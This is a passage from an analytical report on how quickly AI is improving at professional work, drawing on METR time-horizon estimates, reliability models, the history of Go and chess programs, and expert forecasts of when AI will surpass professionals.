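Lower scores may also reflect longer tasks. In GDPval, models' win rate against professionals was highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, corrects for length by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate.

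For METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), researchers estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, without running new experiments. They assumed that a model with a 50% time horizon of *h* succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t* with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t))).

If *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Where METR had only an overall score, it used a β of about 0.6, at which doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers also allowed for lucky guesses.

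In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming. Their horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were 40 to 100 times shorter. For example, a model with a 100-minute horizon in programming would complete a 20-minute programming task about 80% of the time. With a two-minute horizon for computer use, it would complete a 20-minute computer-use task only 12% of the time.

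Yet a program can check both kinds of task automatically. In the computer-use tests, it inspects the state of the website or computer at the end. METR mentions inaccurate mouse clicks as one possible reason for the low scores. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined in that test to such clicks. A good check doesn't help much until a model can perform the basic actions. These results are old by late 2026, and Opus 5's scores in EngiWorld suggest that computer use has improved since. METR had already found it improving at about the same rate as programming, but roughly two years behind.

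METR's comparison includes almost no work that is hard to check, because researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to score. The exception is driving, where METR used data on Tesla's self-driving software instead of a benchmark and found slower progress. Wei's rule would predict this, since a car has to be tested on real roads, but the slower progress could also be due to driving's different systems, physical equipment and low tolerance for error. METR adds that researchers may tend to publish benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen. This would make AI look better overall, whereas selecting tasks that models fail makes it look worse.

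In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) again says that time horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that an eight-hour horizon is closer to eight hours of work by a new employee or outside contractor than by someone who already knows the job. Two tasks with the same measured length can therefore be very different in a real workplace if one depends more on context that a newcomer lacks.

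### What a fair test would need

A fair test of Wei's rule would compare tasks that differ in how easy they are to check but are otherwise as similar as possible. In accounting, one pair might be matching a company's records to its bank statements, where any remaining difference shows up at once, and deciding how to record an unusual lease, where only another expert can judge the answer. Professionals would do both tasks first, and the researchers would keep the pair if they took about as long on each and failed about as often.

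They would also have to measure checkability before trying any model, for instance by recording how long grading takes and how often graders agree. GDPval's existing agreement figures can't be used for this because they depend partly on the models' skill. Graders agreed more often about weak models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The researchers would have to give both tasks in a pair equally complete context and keep tasks even if models solved them. They would also need to correct for grading errors, which are likely to be more common in the task that is harder to check.

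Such a test would need about 384 tasks of each kind to detect a difference between success rates of 60% and 50%, according to the formula for comparing two groups of patients. Pairing the tasks carefully could reduce that number, but GDPx has only 206 tasks in total.

*APEX-Agents* (2026) comes closest to answering this question in some respects. It gives agents 160 tasks each in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, all in the same kind of simulated office. Experienced professionals expected the tasks to take one to two hours on average. *ShellBench* (2026), another test of agents, says that a language model grades the *APEX-Agents* tasks using rubrics. *APEX-Agents* can show whether a model is better at banking or law, but not whether ease of checking is the reason, because work in the three fields is about equally hard to check.

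Artificial Analysis compares models in six fields, including finance, law, medicine and engineering. Claude Fable 5 led all six rankings when they appeared, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. This is some evidence that general ability carries over between professions. But Artificial Analysis uses a different mix of tests for each field, so a higher score in engineering than in medicine wouldn't mean that engineering is easier for AI.

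Patwardhan and colleagues tested hidden context separately by shortening the requests, but none of the other possible explanations has been tested this way. The computer-use results show that ease of checking isn't enough on its own, but its effect is hard to separate from those of training data and commercial effort. Software, for example, has automatic tests, a huge amount of public code and many paying customers. Law is more useful for separating these effects because it has plenty of public text and wealthy clients but few automatic checks. In Agents' Last Exam, scores for business and law were in the middle, which is consistent with checking being important, but one group of fields isn't enough to establish that.

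Training experiments could separate these causes better. Developers could give two copies of a model the same amount of practice in one profession, using easily checked tasks for one copy and expert-graded tasks for the other. They could then test both copies on new tasks of each kind. Yin and colleagues did something similar with mathematics and conversation, but not with professional work.

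## How fast could professional skill go from weak to superhuman?

Low scores on today's professional tests would be a poor guide to AI's future skill if it improved at professional work as suddenly as it seemed to improve at Go. AlphaGo first beat a professional in October 2015 and beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Whether that counts as fast depends on the date from which one measures progress.

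### From beginner to champion

Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs had passed human beginners by 1987 and became superhuman in 2017, a gap of at least thirty years. Grace made the estimate for AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress and has made similar estimates for other tasks.

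AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures from 1957, when a program played at about a beginner's level, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902 and passed Kasparov's 2851. It doesn't count Deep Blue's win in 1997, because winning one match doesn't prove a higher rating. For draughts (checkers), AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. AI Impacts (2020) also covers StarCraft, a video game, and ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs.

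| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Superhuman, 2017 | 30 years or more |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional level | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

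Chess ratings show the pace of improvement well enough, though the early dates are rough. Programs gained about 2,100 Elo points in the 49 years up to 2006, or 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, an average gain of 47 points a year since 2006. The pace therefore changed little as programs passed the best humans. At 43 points a year, a program needs about nine years to go from winning one game in four against the human champion to winning three in four.

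Go programs made the same step much faster. In 2011 the program Zen ranked as a 5-dan amateur, better than the vast majority of hobbyists, and five years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Some of this jump came from more computing power. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors against Fan Hui. But AlphaGo also won almost all its games against other programs while running on a single machine, so most of the improvement came from the method.

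### What experts expected of Go

After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, guessed in *Wired* that it would take about ten more years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar figure that year in *Superintelligence*, reasoning that programs were improving by about one dan a year. AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016, nineteen years after Deep Blue's victory and less than two years after Coulom's guess.

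Ten years was a sensible estimate if programmers kept improving Monte Carlo tree search, but DeepMind added neural networks to it. Researchers revised their views only after they saw the result against Fan Hui. A few weeks before the match with Lee, one researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are humans dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought superhuman play was probably within reach.

Experts have overestimated the pace of AI progress just as badly as they have underestimated it. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov 39 years after that prediction.

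### The case for a similar jump

AlphaGo could play only Go, so its progress did not make AI better at medicine. A new language model can improve at many kinds of work at once. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into an index of general capability. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on this index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software, where Fable scores 167. Neither model is a specialist that fails outside its field, though work in both mathematics and software is easy to check.

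The main evidence on speed comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced them, found that the length of task the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the more recent growth is tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer be scaled up so quickly.

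That slowdown hadn't appeared by 20 November 2026, when METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new test suite includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is still about 3.6 months. To go from a 40-hour working week to a 2,000-hour working year, the horizon has to grow fiftyfold, or 5.6 doublings. That would take 20 months at the recent pace and more than three years at the older one.

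Hard benchmarks have fallen quickly too, as FrontierMath's top tier did in fourteen months. AI may now be speeding up its own development. METR examined internal data at Anthropic for about eleven weeks in 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

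Outsiders can't check that estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warned that its measure covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR, which saw the private data, is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

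### How much of the trend applies to real work

METR measures time horizons on tasks that a program can score, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and results that no algorithm can score, and that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

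The November update therefore added work that requires judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble much of a banker's or doctor's work more closely than fixing a bug does.

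OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at the company's own research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

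METR's formula relating success to task length allows a rough comparison. With its usual β of 0.6, the rise in success from 23% to 46% in seven months corresponds to 1.75 doublings of the time horizon, or one every four months. The rise on the longer tasks corresponds to one doubling every 3.3 months. By this estimate, the horizon for real research work is growing about as fast as METR's, but in October it was only two to three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon for real work would be a little over a year behind.

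The estimate could be too optimistic if OpenAI's researchers have simply learned which tasks to give to agents. The two measures also time tasks differently. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Ramez Naam, a technology writer, notes that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of that time.

Naam reads the evidence much more pessimistically because he looks at 80% success instead of 50%. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for tasks inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Agents may therefore be getting better at long tasks without becoming reliable at short ones.

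### Feedback that takes years

Waiting for results may slow AI's progress in the professions more than a shortage of computing power. Running more of AlphaGo Zero's games at once would have given it more data per round of training, but each round still had to finish before the next could build on it. If a program for treating heart disease needs twenty such rounds and each patient's result takes a year, it will need twenty years, however many patients take part.

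A language model may not need that many rounds, because it starts from what doctors already know. Researchers can also use earlier signs, such as tumour size instead of survival, if those signs predict the outcome well. Slow feedback should therefore delay AI more in surpassing the best doctors than in matching a good one.

Expert data are instead scarce because they are expensive to produce. If a professional needs four hours to write and check one training task, producing one task for each game in AlphaGo Zero's first training run would take about 9,800 working years. But Yin and colleagues got large improvements from 5,000 prompts. Producing 5,000 professional tasks would take ten working years, which a large AI developer can easily afford. The scarcity is more serious in small specialities, where only a few hundred people could write the tasks.

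### What 50% success leaves out

A client who needs a tax return or a bracket won't be satisfied with success half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed more often. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, with the minutes measured in human working time. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

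S(t) = 0.5^(t/h),

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability *p* is

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

For 99% success, *t* is (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5) × *h*, or about 0.0145 × *h*. An agent with a 12-hour horizon could therefore do tasks of only about ten minutes with 99% reliability.

Ord's model doesn't match METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put the AI's 50% horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes (289 minutes). AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, rounds this to 4 hours and 50 minutes. Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 0.322 × 289, or 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes.

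Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a curve that lets the risk of failure change during a task. In terms of the 50% horizon, this Weibull curve is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ).

The risk is constant if κ is 1, as Ord assumed, and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value at about 0.6. A lower κ means an agent does better on very long tasks than the constant rate implies, but worse on short ones.

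| Curve | Opus 4.5 at 80% success (METR: 27 minutes) | 12-hour horizon, at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 93 minutes | 10 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, β = 0.6 | 58 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 44 minutes | 37 seconds |

None of these curves gets close to 27 minutes with typical settings. A κ of about 0.48 would fit, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus was in the usual range for AI, which puzzled Ord. The data may be too noisy, since METR's margin of error for the model's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than twenty.

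The uncertainty is much larger for 99% horizons, the task lengths at which AI succeeds 99% of the time. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit the existing data about equally well, yet Ord calculates that one gives a 99% horizon twenty times shorter than the other. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart could take 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, partly because a few faulty tasks would distort them.

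METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If so, the need for reliability would delay AI's mastery of the professions but not prevent it. With a constant failure rate, the 99% horizon has to double 6.1 times to reach today's 50% horizon, which would take 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. With a κ of 0.6, it would take about three years. However, Naam's figures show 80% horizons growing slowly inside OpenAI, which is a reason to doubt METR's expectation.

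A model with a 50% success rate can also be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who can tell in advance which tasks the model always completes can already use it safely for those.

People aren't 99% reliable on long tasks either. The people METR tested succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks. They succeeded on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. Hamilton's κ for people is 0.37, which might mean that they are better than AI at noticing and correcting mistakes. Ord points out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern, because the weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones remain.

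### Current forecasts

In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*, in which an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027. This system does the same coding as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. The definition doesn't include choosing which experiments to run. The group has since revised its forecasts, and in April 2026 it put the doubling time of time horizons at 4 to 4.5 months.

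The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much harder milestone in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which includes finance and most engineering but not surgery.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* scenario (2025) | Replace an AI company's best coder | March 2027 |
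| Metaculus, a forecasting site (July 2026) | Pass four tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | Pass harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

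Much of this spread comes from differing definitions. The two Metaculus questions attract similar numbers of forecasters, but their answers are four years apart. AI Impacts found a far larger effect in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which assigned questions at random. The median answer was 2047 for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for when machines could fully automate every occupation. Because the assignment was random, the 69-year difference must come from the wording.

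Forecast dates are also later when AI has to surpass professionals in every field. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, for each of ten professions, there is a 90% chance AI will surpass the professionals by 2035. If the professions are independent, the chance that AI will surpass all ten by then is only 35%. So someone who expects superhuman engineering, finance and medicine within a decade can still give a late date for AI that beats professionals at everything.

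Forecasters would still disagree somewhat even if they all used the same definition. Those who think skill learned from code and mathematics carries over to other work can extend METR's trend to the professions, perhaps with a delay. Those who think each profession needs its own feedback expect professions with slow feedback to take decades. Several forecasts also rely on the same METR data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic, quotes the AI Futures Project as calling them the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. If the trend doesn't carry over to other work, all of these forecasts will be wrong.

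Few forecasts cover specific professional tasks. In a 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026 and to outperform surgeons by 2053. Language models could write such essays by 2023. The surgery forecast is still open. Robots have operated on eight pig gallbladders, but that doesn't suggest 2053 is too late.

Recent forecasts have again erred in both directions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's estimate was about 2 times. Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But Naam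 calculates that the scenario overestimated, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI could do.

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress on tasks where a program can score the result, as in Go and mathematics, and to overestimate it where AI has to do a whole job, as Hinton did with radiology. Simon and Newell's 1958 chess forecast is an exception. It was too optimistic even though chess has exact rules and a clear result, because computers were far too slow and nobody yet knew how to write a program that could beat a champion.
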